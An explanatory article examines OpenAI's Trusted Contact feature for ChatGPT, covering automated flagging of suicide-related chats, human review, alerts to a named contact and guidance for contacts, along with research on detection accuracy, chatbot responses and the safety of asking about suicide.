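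The study is the closest of these tests to ChatGPT's situation because it uses real chats with an AI system. But six cases are too few to show that the judge rarely misses anyone, because its true detection rate could still be as low as 54%. The conversations came from people who had agreed to share them for research. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

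Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, although OpenAI doesn't say whether Trusted Contact uses it. A psychiatrist used the four-level scale to rate 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, and the researchers converted the tool's scores to the same levels. The tool was good at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct.

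The moderation tool was much worse at telling the four levels apart, with an average F1 of 0.395. It rated 69 of the 123 third-level posts and 21 of the 54 second-level posts as top-level. Language models that followed the psychiatrist's written criteria did better, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.562 and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.505. On a second set of 405 short statements by clinicians, the tool's score for separating low from high severity fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it overrated the less serious statements. A monitoring system with this tendency would send reviewers the conversations of many people who were sad but not in immediate danger.

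Every Reddit post came from a forum about suicide, so the scores don't show how often the tool would flag an ordinary chat. The same psychiatrist wrote the criteria, rated all the posts and wrote the instructions for the language models, which may have helped the models match the ratings.

The phone study does include everyday text. Bloom and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, 171,468 entries, of which 0.44% concerned suicide. It flagged 86% of those, but only 36% of its flags were correct, even though it left more than 98% of the unrelated entries unflagged. When asked to pick out genuine, current statements about the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, it found 65% of them, and 34% of its choices were correct. The researchers had not trained the model for this task, and a newer or specialised one might do better.

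Some tests report far better results. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier that caught 91% of self-harm cases in a set of 662 conversations and raised no false alarms. But 499 of those conversations involved a risk of self-harm or of harm to others, leaving only 163 harmless ones. That is too few to rule out a false-flag rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 5,000 false flags in the invented example.

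### Warning signs from earlier chats

A single conversation may not contain enough information to judge a user's risk. Someone might write about feeling hopeless on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published on 14 May 2026, a week after Trusted Contact launched, announced a way to connect such chats.

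OpenAI developed what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time, which it does not specify, and that it does not use them to personalise ChatGPT in general. Mental health professionals advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how much of the past to include.

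In OpenAI's tests of simulated high-risk situations, the May updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within one long conversation. Across several conversations, where the summaries matter, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

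OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake in a summary, such as a joke recorded as a real threat, could affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later chats.

All of these results concern ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says the summaries help ChatGPT calm a situation, refuse dangerous details or suggest something safer. It doesn't say in the announcement that they also feed the automated monitoring behind Trusted Contact, and its help pages for users and contacts don't mention them. They would be useful there, since a worrying message is more concerning when it follows a week of others. But so far there is no evidence that a user's earlier chats affect whether an alert goes out.

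Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the parental alerts using more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Its testers wrote openly on these accounts about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts seemed to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a single conversation was.

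OpenAI offered another explanation, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It said linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. This weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove the explanation about history, because the older accounts had also been linked for longer and had received hundreds of prompts.

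The headline figure also makes the system look worse than the test justifies. All 450 prompts came from one account, psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of them called for crisis resources, and a single alert could reasonably cover many messages. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. If Trusted Contact works the same way, it could miss a user who mentions suicide to ChatGPT for the first time. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two features use the same detection software.

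### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI acknowledges that "no system is perfect", but it gives no error rates for Trusted Contact. Several other basic facts are also missing:

- how serious a conversation must be before the software flags it, and whether that threshold has changed since launch
- how many flags, and how many alerts after human review, turn out to be false alarms
- how many people at serious risk the monitoring misses
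- how well it works in different languages.

OpenAI could estimate false alarms from its reviewers' decisions, though it would need to follow up with users or contacts to learn how often the reviewers were wrong. Missed cases are harder to count, because someone has to read conversations the software did not flag. Ash's makers could do this with users who had agreed to share their chats for research. OpenAI tells Trusted Contact users that a conversation will not go to human review unless they receive a warning first. OpenAI would probably need a separate group of volunteers to check for missed cases without breaking that promise.

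Results by language matter because OpenAI offers the feature in most countries. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compares models on the same calls in Arabic and in machine-translated English. The English model missed 2 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among the 42 others, while the Arabic model missed 6 and raised 3 false alarms. With so few calls, the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI has far more data to answer the question for its own system, but a user who writes to ChatGPT in Arabic cannot find out whether the monitoring works as well as it does in English.

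## The warning to the user and the human review

When a conversation is flagged, the user sees the warning before anyone reviews the conversation. Trained reviewers then assess it, and only they can approve an alert.

The warning encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and includes conversation starters. OpenAI's launch post mentions these but doesn't quote any. OpenAI's setup guide suggests wording for a similar conversation, such as "I think I need some extra support", which a user could also send as a text message.

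Some news reports leave out the reviewers. NPR wrote in September 2026 that if the chatbot detects a serious risk, "it will alert" the user's Trusted Contact. The Indian broadcaster NDTV described the review correctly in May, but wondered what would happen if the machine were now "a mandatory reporter". The software can't send an alert by itself, and nobody receives one unless the user has named a contact.

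According to the launch post, the reviewers only have to find that a conversation "may indicate a serious safety concern" for an alert to go out. They can also decide against an alert, so one doesn't always follow the warning. OpenAI doesn't describe any later message telling the user how the review ended, so someone who has seen the warning might have to ask the contact whether an alert arrived.

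### From message to alert in under an hour

OpenAI says it aims to review these cases in under one hour. The table follows Maya and her brother Tom, from the earlier example, through an evening when OpenAI meets that target. Tom has accepted the role, and the times are invented.

| Time | What happens | What OpenAI says about this step |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | Maya writes that she is thinking about suicide | Talk of suicide counts if it suggests a serious safety concern |
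| 21:41 | The software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT warns Maya | The warning includes conversation starters |
| 21:45 | Maya can call or text Tom herself | ChatGPT encourages this but doesn't require it |
| 22:05 | A reviewer opens the conversation | A small, specially trained team does this work |
| 22:20 | The reviewer finds a possible serious concern | The aim is to finish in under one hour |
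| 22:21 | ChatGPT sends Tom an alert | It may use email, text message, WhatsApp or the app |
| 22:50 | Tom looks at his phone | A contact may not always be available |

Tom sees the alert 70 minutes after Maya's message, even though the review took less than an hour. On another night the review might take three hours, or Tom might be asleep until morning. OpenAI hasn't published actual review times or said whether the hour starts with the user's message, the flag or the moment a case reaches a reviewer.

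The target is ambitious compared with that of the parental version, as described by the security company Bitdefender. It says OpenAI tries to reach parents within a few hours after moderators confirm a concern about a teenager.

A quick review also leaves Maya less time to tell Tom in her own words. OpenAI mentions no pause between the warning and the review, so she has only as long as the reviewers take. If she reaches him at 21:45, he may still get an alert at 22:21, because OpenAI doesn't say that contacting him ends the process.

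It is also unclear whether she could stop the alert. She could remove Tom in Settings, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that cancels an alert already under review. ChatGPT would notify him of the removal anyway, which might worry him just as much. Deleting the conversation may not help either. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days but can keep data longer for safety reasons.

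### What is known about the reviewers

OpenAI describes the Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team with special training. It doesn't say how many there are, what qualifications they have, what the training covers, or whether they work for OpenAI or a contractor. The US privacy policy allows either, since it lists companies that provide "support and safety services" among those that may handle personal data.

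OpenAI has said more about the people who check for threats of violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published nine days before Trusted Contact launched, says that these reviewers work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and a duty of confidentiality. They look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time.

If the Trusted Contact team works the same way, a reviewer could read much more than the message that caused the flag. That would help the reviewer tell a novelist from someone in danger, but it would also expose more of the user's private life. On its Trusted Contact pages, OpenAI says only that reviewers look at "the conversation" or "the situation".

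NDTV guessed that the reviewers were in Silicon Valley and hoped they would understand Indian and other cultures. OpenAI doesn't say where they are or which languages they read. To meet a one-hour target in most of the world's countries, OpenAI would need reviewers on duty through the night who can read many languages or who rely on machine translation.

### No warning, no review

OpenAI promises on its main help page that if users don't receive a warning, their conversation "will not be sent for human review" and their contact will not be notified. Users can therefore tell when one of their conversations has been flagged and sent to a reviewer, at least for this feature.

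The promised warning almost certainly doesn't extend to OpenAI's other safety checks. *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff assessing flagged accounts and conversations for signs of violence, but mentions no advance warning. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which covers all of OpenAI's services, says the company's team may review flagged content. If Maya wrote something that looked like a threat against a colleague, a reviewer could read it even if she had never seen a Trusted Contact warning.

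OpenAI's US privacy policy is even broader. It allows the company to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse, and to use personal data "to prevent harm to you or others". The promise does not appear in the policy. OpenAI updated the policy eleven days after the launch, but the section on who may receive personal data lists the parents of linked teenagers and not trusted contacts.

OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone reviews conversations about suicide when an adult has no trusted contact. In August 2025 it described human review only for threats to other people, and in its later pages it neither confirms nor rules out a wider practice.

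Taken literally, the promise could also block an alert that someone needs. A user might close the app or lose their connection before the warning appears, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would then hold back the review or count the warning as delivered.

### Why tell the user first?

The user agreed to the feature at a calmer time, perhaps months earlier, and may have forgotten about it. A warning reminds them of it when it matters and gives them a chance to speak to the contact first, so that the contact hears the news from them rather than from a company. A user whose novel set off a false alarm can tell the contact to ignore the alert.

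If ChatGPT told the contact about a user's distress without warning the user, the user would probably find out when the contact called. They might then never confide in ChatGPT again.

The drawback is that a user may stop writing as soon as the warning appears. This does limited harm to the current review, because the reviewers already have the messages that led to the flag. The greater risk is that in later conversations, a user who has learned what triggers the warning could avoid the subject, only hint at it, or move to a chatbot without this feature. The software would then have less to detect, and ChatGPT would have fewer chances to suggest a helpline.

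NPR reported in August 2026 on Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman whose death Axios had mentioned a year earlier. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she had named one of them as her contact, an alert could have reached that person. But someone determined to keep this secret might not have named anyone, or might have stopped typing at the first warning.

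OpenAI could measure how often users continue a conversation after a warning, contact the person they named, or turn the feature off. It has published none of these figures, so the fear that users will fall silent is plausible but untested.

### When the user says no

A user who sees the warning can also tell ChatGPT that they don't want to talk to anyone. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) tested how chatbots respond to that kind of refusal in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. Every conversation opened with a statement expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act on them.

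Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, whether a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would bring up help again.

All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through an average of 0.01 refusals, the fewest, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94, the most. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models, including the default model for free ChatGPT users.

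| Model | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 1.6% |

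The default model never persisted through all ten refusals. It asked about the user's safety in 98.4% of its replies while the user was refusing help, but almost stopped asking once the conversation turned to castles. In both pairs of older and newer OpenAI models, the newer model's average persistence was about half that of the older one.

The severity of the suicidal thoughts made some difference. Across all the chatbots, a stated intention to act was associated with 1.26 more sustained refusals than a passive wish to be dead. Chatbots also brought up help again in 68.4% of the conversations about intent, compared with 40.0% of those about passive thoughts.

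Users may need more than repeated advice to seek help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbots that stopped giving this advice soonest were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Trusted Contact's conversation starters at least address one possible obstacle, not knowing what to say.

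The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, with no hidden instructions from the company. They did not test the Trusted Contact warning or the ChatGPT app, which may add instructions and safety layers. Real people would also vary their refusals more than a script does. The results therefore can't show what ChatGPT says after a warning.

They do give a reason for a human review that doesn't depend on whether the chatbot persists. OpenAI doesn't describe any point at which a user's refusal ends the review. If Maya told ChatGPT that she didn't want to talk to Tom, and the model dropped the subject, a reviewer could still decide to alert him.

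### The privacy objection

People tell ChatGPT things they have told no one else, and Trusted Contact allows strangers to read some of them. Because the software raises false alarms, these reviewers will sometimes read the private thoughts of people who were never in serious danger. NDTV warned that a safeguard can "quickly feel like surveillance", and that users may stop being honest if they know the chatbot might tell a parent or spouse.

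OpenAI addresses privacy concerns by having users choose the contact and tick a consent box, and by telling the contact little and showing them none of the chat. This gives good protection to people whose greatest fear is that a relative will read their messages.

Users have less protection from the reviewers, who read conversations the contact never sees. Keeping the transcript from Tom doesn't help Maya if she objects to a stranger at OpenAI reading it. She has to rely on her earlier consent and on the warning. Her consent would mean more if OpenAI told users before they ticked the box who the reviewers are, how much they read and how long they keep it. The help pages don't reproduce the text beside the box, so it is hard to tell how much of this that text covers.

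A user who doesn't name a contact avoids this review, but OpenAI can still review their chats for other reasons. Naming a contact therefore reduces privacy less than it may seem to, although a conversation about suicide is among the most sensitive a reviewer could read.

Therapists also sometimes have to break a confidence. In the United States, they generally have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a client at serious risk of suicide. Depending on the state and the case, this can include telling a relative without the client's agreement. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist at Fortis Healthcare in India, told NDTV that a therapist understands when and how to involve someone else, and should ideally do so with consent.

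Trusted Contact obtains that consent in advance, which a therapist may not have done. But a therapist can question the client, draw on what they know about the client, and suggest a different relative if the obvious choice would make things worse. OpenAI describes no contact between its reviewers and the user. The reviewers judge from text and can alert only the person the user named.

### Whether OpenAI calls the police

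In August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The policy for adults seems to be the same now, though OpenAI's more recent pages don't restate it. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it described only what ChatGPT does in the conversation, such as directing them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

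But OpenAI's US privacy policy allows it to share personal data with government authorities to protect the safety of its users, and makes no exception for self-harm. OpenAI will probably not call the police when an adult talks about suicide, but it has not firmly promised not to.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The total alone doesn't show what the cases involved, but under OpenAI's published criteria they should concern danger to others.

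An alert could still lead to police coming to the user's door. It advises the contact to call local emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety, and in some places those services send police.

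## The alert and what the contact is asked to do

If the reviewers find a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the alert through the same channels as the invitation: email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app message, depending on the contact's details. OpenAI's launch post didn't list WhatsApp. ChatGPT may use more than one channel, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it sends a second alert if the contact never opens the first.

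### What the alert says

OpenAI's main help page includes a sample alert of about 140 words. The table goes through it in order.

| Part of the alert | What the contact reads | What the contact still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name and reason | The user recently discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern | When the conversation took place, and whether the user has a plan |
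| Why this person | They are listed as the user's trusted contact | Whether anyone else knows |
| Request | Reach out to the user, since small actions can help | How soon to do it |
| Guidance | A link to tips on supportive conversations | Whether to mention the alert |
| Responsibility | They are not responsible for the user's safety and need not act as a counsellor | Who else is supporting the user |
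| Possible error | The systems can misread a conversation, and the user may feel differently now | How often alerts are false alarms |
| Immediate danger | Call local emergency services or a crisis helpline | Where the user is |

The sample alert refers only to "our systems" and doesn't mention human review, so a contact who reads nothing else might assume that software sent it automatically and take it less seriously. OpenAI's guide for contacts explains that trained reviewers are involved, but a worried friend may not open the guide before calling.

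The statement about responsibility could spare a contact some guilt. It also describes the contact as part of "a broader support network", which not every user has. For some users, the contact may be the only person who knows they are at risk. Owens, Owen and colleagues (2011), in *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks*, cite research showing that 75% of people who die by suicide are not under the care of a mental health team.

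### What the alert leaves out

OpenAI withholds the transcript and all other details of the chat to protect the user's privacy, which probably makes people more willing to enrol. Maya, from the earlier examples, might want her brother Tom to know she is in danger without him finding out that she had been writing about him. OpenAI has published nothing showing how much this affects sign-ups.

The contact learns very little from the alert. Judging by the sample, Tom would get the same message whether Maya had described a plan to harm herself that night or a reviewer had misread her short story.

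Even people with much more information find this hard to judge. Owens and colleagues interviewed 31 relatives, friends and colleagues of 14 people aged 18 to 34 who had died by suicide in England and Wales. Nearly all could identify warning signs in hindsight, but at the time they had also seen what the researchers call "countersigns", such as the person going to work, joking with friends, making plans or saying that everything was fine. One man had told a friend several times that he was going to kill himself, but he said it with a smile, and the friend wasn't convinced.

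An alert would have removed some of that ambiguity by stating explicitly that the person has been talking about suicide. But the countersigns could return as soon as the contact calls. If Maya laughs and tells Tom that ChatGPT overreacted, he has to weigh her reassurance against an alert that includes a warning that it may be wrong.

The interviews can't show how often relatives misjudge a crisis. The researchers studied only deaths, with no prevented suicides for comparison, and bereaved people search their memories for signs they may have missed.

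OpenAI could tell contacts more without quoting the chat. It could give the time of the conversation and say that a trained person had reviewed it, which would reveal almost nothing new about the user. Adding the reviewer's view of the urgency would be riskier, because the reviewer would have based that rating on text alone, and a contact who saw a lower rating might wait until morning to respond.

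### The conversation OpenAI suggests

OpenAI's guide for contacts describes their role as checking in, listening and helping the person find more support. It includes conversation starters for each stage of the talk.

The contact is asked to try to find a private moment and open gently, perhaps by saying "I care about you, and I wanted to check in." OpenAI says the contact can keep the conversation general at first, but it doesn't say whether to mention the alert. Maya has seen the warning, so she may guess why Tom is calling. Another suggested opening is to say that she hasn't seemed like herself lately, which would be untrue if Tom had noticed nothing. Telling her about the alert would be more honest.

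The contact's next step is to listen. OpenAI recommends asking open questions, such as what the hardest part has been, and advises against trying to solve the problem straight away.

A contact who is worried about suicide should then ask about it plainly: "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" If the answer is yes, OpenAI suggests thanking the person for saying so and asking whether they are thinking of hurting themselves today or soon. The second question is especially important after an alert, because the contact can learn from the answer how urgent the situation is.

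The guide also warns against minimising the person's feelings, judging them or making them feel guilty, for instance by pointing out how much their death would hurt others. *Associations of training to assist a suicidal person*, a paper based on a national survey in Australia, notes that friends and relatives may respond dismissively or with disapproval, which can shut down communication. Guilt could be especially harmful to someone who already feels like a burden.

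The contact can then offer to help the person reach a helpline, a mental health professional or someone else they trust. OpenAI suggests calling or texting a crisis line together. Before the conversation ends, the two should agree on when to talk again, perhaps later that day or the next.

OpenAI says the guide is based on outside expert advice but cites no trial of these steps. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains that researchers can't feasibly run trials that randomly assign friends and relatives to help a suicidal person in particular ways, so they ask experts which actions are likely to help.

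In *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) asked two panels to rate 436 statements about how a member of the public could help someone who is suicidal. One panel had 41 suicide prevention professionals, and the other had 35 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The guidelines kept the 164 statements that at least 80% of each panel endorsed, compared with 30 statements in the 2008 version.

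This is good evidence that professionals and people with personal experience agree on the advice, but it doesn't show that following the advice prevents deaths. Ross and colleagues also recruited only in English-speaking countries, while OpenAI offers Trusted Contact in most of the world. The company doesn't say whether it used these guidelines.

### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Many people, including some doctors, are afraid that asking someone about suicide will put the idea into their head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary care doctors in which 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because doing so might encourage suicidal thoughts. In an English survey of 103 general practitioners, a third believed such questions could induce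 thoughts of self-harm.

OpenAI tells contacts that, according to research, asking someone about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Reviews of the evidence largely support this. Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In one school study, researchers asked 1,172 students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. The students who were asked reported less distress.

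*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined the results of 13 articles and found that assessing suicidality had no significant harmful effect.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), a larger analysis, combined 18 studies. They had 13,192 participants in total, according to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research. After people answered questions about suicide or saw related material, their suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, a small change, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower.

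In a more cautious review, Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues examined 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

These reviews probably share many of the same studies, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The evidence that asking helps is weaker than the evidence that it does no harm. Some of the papers Dazzi and colleagues reviewed tested telephone counselling or follow-up calls, and people may have improved because of that support.

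The averages can also hide differences in how people react. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. The women's ratings of how suicidal they felt rose during 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%.

Later studies that questioned people repeatedly in daily life also found mixed reactions. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, frequent questions did not make suicidal thoughts worse overall, but a few participants gave negative feedback. Some high-risk participants in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* said the surveys intensified or triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it led to planning or suicidal behaviour.

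In most of this research, researchers or clinicians ask the questions. A brother might ask in a panic, or not know what to do if the answer is yes, so OpenAI's claim is a little broader than the evidence for it. The advice is still sound, because a contact who doesn't ask may never find out that the danger is immediate.

It could also help people who would otherwise say nothing. Owens and colleagues interviewed one man who was terrified that saying the wrong words to his partner might "tip her over the edge". Others feared that the person they were worried about would cut them off.

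### If the person won't talk or can't be reached

Some people will refuse to talk. If the contact believes the person can stay safe for now, OpenAI advises respecting the refusal and making clear that the offer to talk remains open. The contact might also ask whether the person would find it easier to talk to someone else.

If the contact can't reach the person, OpenAI suggests trying another way to get in touch. The contact can also consider asking another trusted person who may be able to check on them.

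OpenAI tells contacts to call local emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm themselves or cannot stay safe, or if the contact feels unsafe. A helpline can also advise the contact on what to do next.

The hardest of these cases to judge is when the person refuses to talk. They probably haven't said whether they have a plan, so the contact has to guess whether they are safe.

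Calling another friend can also feel like a betrayal, since the user chose to let only one person know. Owens and colleagues spoke to a man who had promised his partner not to tell her mother about her distress. He kept the promise and later regretted it. A user can make this easier by agreeing in advance on who else the contact may call.

### An alert at ten past one

Suppose ChatGPT sends Tom an alert about Maya at 01:10. He lives three hours away and sees it when he wakes at 01:35. He calls her twice, gets no answer and sends a text. Maya usually silences her phone at midnight, so Tom can't tell whether she is asleep or in serious danger.

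The alert doesn't help him decide between the two. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for a contact to reply to an alert or ask a reviewer how serious the conversation looked. Parents with questions about a safety notification can contact OpenAI Support, but Support can't give them the transcript.

Following the guide, Tom calls Leila, a neighbour who has a key to Maya's flat. If Leila answers, she can knock on Maya's door. Maya might be upset but willing to talk to Tom on Leila's phone. He would then ask whether she is thinking about ending her life and whether she might act on those thoughts tonight. If she says that she has had the thoughts but has no plan and feels safe with Leila there, Leila would stay and Tom would arrange to call again at nine.

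If Leila doesn't answer either, Tom has to choose between waiting and calling emergency services. He could call a helpline to talk it through, but he shouldn't let that delay him if he already thinks Maya is in immediate danger. He remembers that she sounded hopeless on Sunday, and nobody else can check on her, so he calls emergency services. The dispatcher may cover his area and not hers, so he needs her full address ready.

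Maya may just have been asleep, and strangers at her door at two in the morning could frighten her. She might be angry with Tom or remove him as her contact. These are serious risks, and fear of them can stop people from calling. In one case that Owens and colleagues studied, a friend didn't call the police because she knew the man was afraid of being "sectioned", or detained under mental health law. But if Tom waits and Maya is in danger, he may not get another chance to help. Since she hasn't answered and he has a recent reason to worry, he is right to call.

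Tom and Maya could have prepared for some of this when she named him. He could have asked for Leila's number, and Maya could have set her phone to let his calls through at night.

### Why OpenAI says this is not an emergency service

OpenAI's main reason is that a contact may not be able to respond or reach the user right away. Trusted Contact relies on one volunteer, who may be asleep or hours away, while an emergency line has staff on duty who can send help.

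The alert can come too late or not at all. The software may miss a conversation that should trigger one, and the one-hour review time is only a target. OpenAI says its notifications to parents are "not real-time monitoring", and the same is true of a Trusted Contact alert, which has to wait for a reviewer.

A stronger objection is that OpenAI's reviewers have read the conversation, but they leave the decision about calling an ambulance to a contact who hasn't. Tom can do things a reviewer can't, such as recognising that Maya sounds unlike herself or calling a neighbour with a key. That is a good reason to involve him, but it doesn't explain why the alert can't tell him how urgent the reviewer thought the situation was.

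## Who has been reached since launch, May to December 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users have an accepted contact or how many alerts it has sent. The public record since May is mainly press reports, a journalist's test of the feature in September, and OpenAI's notes on changes to ChatGPT.

### May: one account at a time

TechCrunch pointed out at launch that Trusted Contact is optional and that anyone can have several ChatGPT accounts. The feature therefore covers only people who enrol, and only on the account where they enrolled. TechCrunch saw a similar weakness in the parental controls.

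Suppose Maya, whose brother Tom is her contact, opens a second account for her fiction. If she talks about suicide there, ChatGPT has nobody to alert. She could fill in the form again on that account, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Tom can be the contact for both.

The limit is more serious for parental controls, because a teenager can escape supervision by opening an unlinked account. An optional feature should let adults switch accounts to keep a conversation private. But Maya might just forget which account she is using.

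Once users have set up Trusted Contact, they don't need to do anything else, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026). But they first have to know that the feature exists.

### September: NPR looks for the feature

Four months after the launch, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it.

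Her colleague Megan Lim, a radio producer who had never used ChatGPT, then installed the app on her phone. She saw a welcome message, created an account and was asked to pick a voice. Nothing during sign-up mentioned Trusted Contact.

Lim asked ChatGPT whether it had such a feature for people with mental health issues. It replied that it didn't see one for that scenario and added, "Maybe you're thinking of another app". When Chatterjee insisted that she meant OpenAI's ChatGPT, it corrected itself and said the feature was for serious safety concerns, not general stress.

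ChatGPT's later answers were accurate. According to them, users have to turn the feature on in Settings, and ChatGPT can't notify anyone for a person who hasn't. It can still respond supportively, including by urging the person to contact a loved one or call 988.

This was a journalist's trial with a handful of people and one new account, so it can't show what share of users have seen a notice. OpenAI may also show notices to some people and not others, and chatbots can answer the same question differently in different conversations. Lim appears to have been speaking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available in voice, so a typed question might have got the right answer the first time.

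It is harder to explain why sign-up didn't mention the feature, since Lim went through those screens before she asked anything. Chatterjee knew Trusted Contact existed and pushed back on the wrong answer, but someone outside a newsroom who had only heard of the feature from a friend might have believed ChatGPT and given up.

### What "good adoption" could mean

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, but gave no numbers. She may have meant people who had opened the form, sent an invitation or had one accepted. Alerts can be sent only for the last group.

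Even if millions of people had a trusted contact, most of those at risk might not. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or nine million people, had one. In a given week, about 1.35 million users have chats that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If they enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, only 13,500 of them would have a contact. If they were ten times as likely to enrol, 135,000 would, or one in ten. The 1% is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

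A count of alerts would help, but it would be hard to interpret alone because it could rise if more people enrolled, if OpenAI made the software more sensitive, or if more users were in danger. OpenAI already publishes a quarterly total of its referrals to the police, so it could presumably do the same for alerts. It also invites feedback on Trusted Contact through its help page but hasn't published what users or contacts have said.

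NPR tested whether people could find the feature but did not test whether an alert would arrive. The closest outside test of delivery is still Common Sense Media's trial of the parental alerts, and its results may not apply to the adult feature. Two adults could run a similar trial by making one the other's Trusted Contact, but faking a crisis would take up reviewers' time.

### The gap in voice conversations

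Raila also told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company was working on it. Two months earlier, in July, OpenAI had released a new set of voice models called GPT-Live. *GPT-Live*, OpenAI's safety document for that release, described safeguards "designed to be on par" with those for its text models. Both statements can be true if the document's claim covers only the models and the filters around them, but a reader could easily assume that alerts worked in voice too.

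People can spend a lot of time using voice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from late October, Plus subscribers get three hours in any 24-hour period, and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan have no fixed limit. Users can keep talking while their phone is locked, and they can set the mobile app to start every new chat in voice. An enrolled user who chose that setting would be outside Trusted Contact's coverage from the start of each new chat.

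OpenAI adds a transcript to the chat after each voice conversation, though it warns that the text may not match exactly what the user or ChatGPT said. Users can also type while voice is on. OpenAI doesn't say whether the automated monitoring for Trusted Contact scans the transcripts or those typed messages.

A user whose phone is locked might not see the warning that has to come before any human review. ChatGPT could read the warning aloud, but the app also works through a car's speakers, where passengers would hear it. An on-screen notice would be more private, and Voice already uses one when a connected app needs the user's approval for an action.

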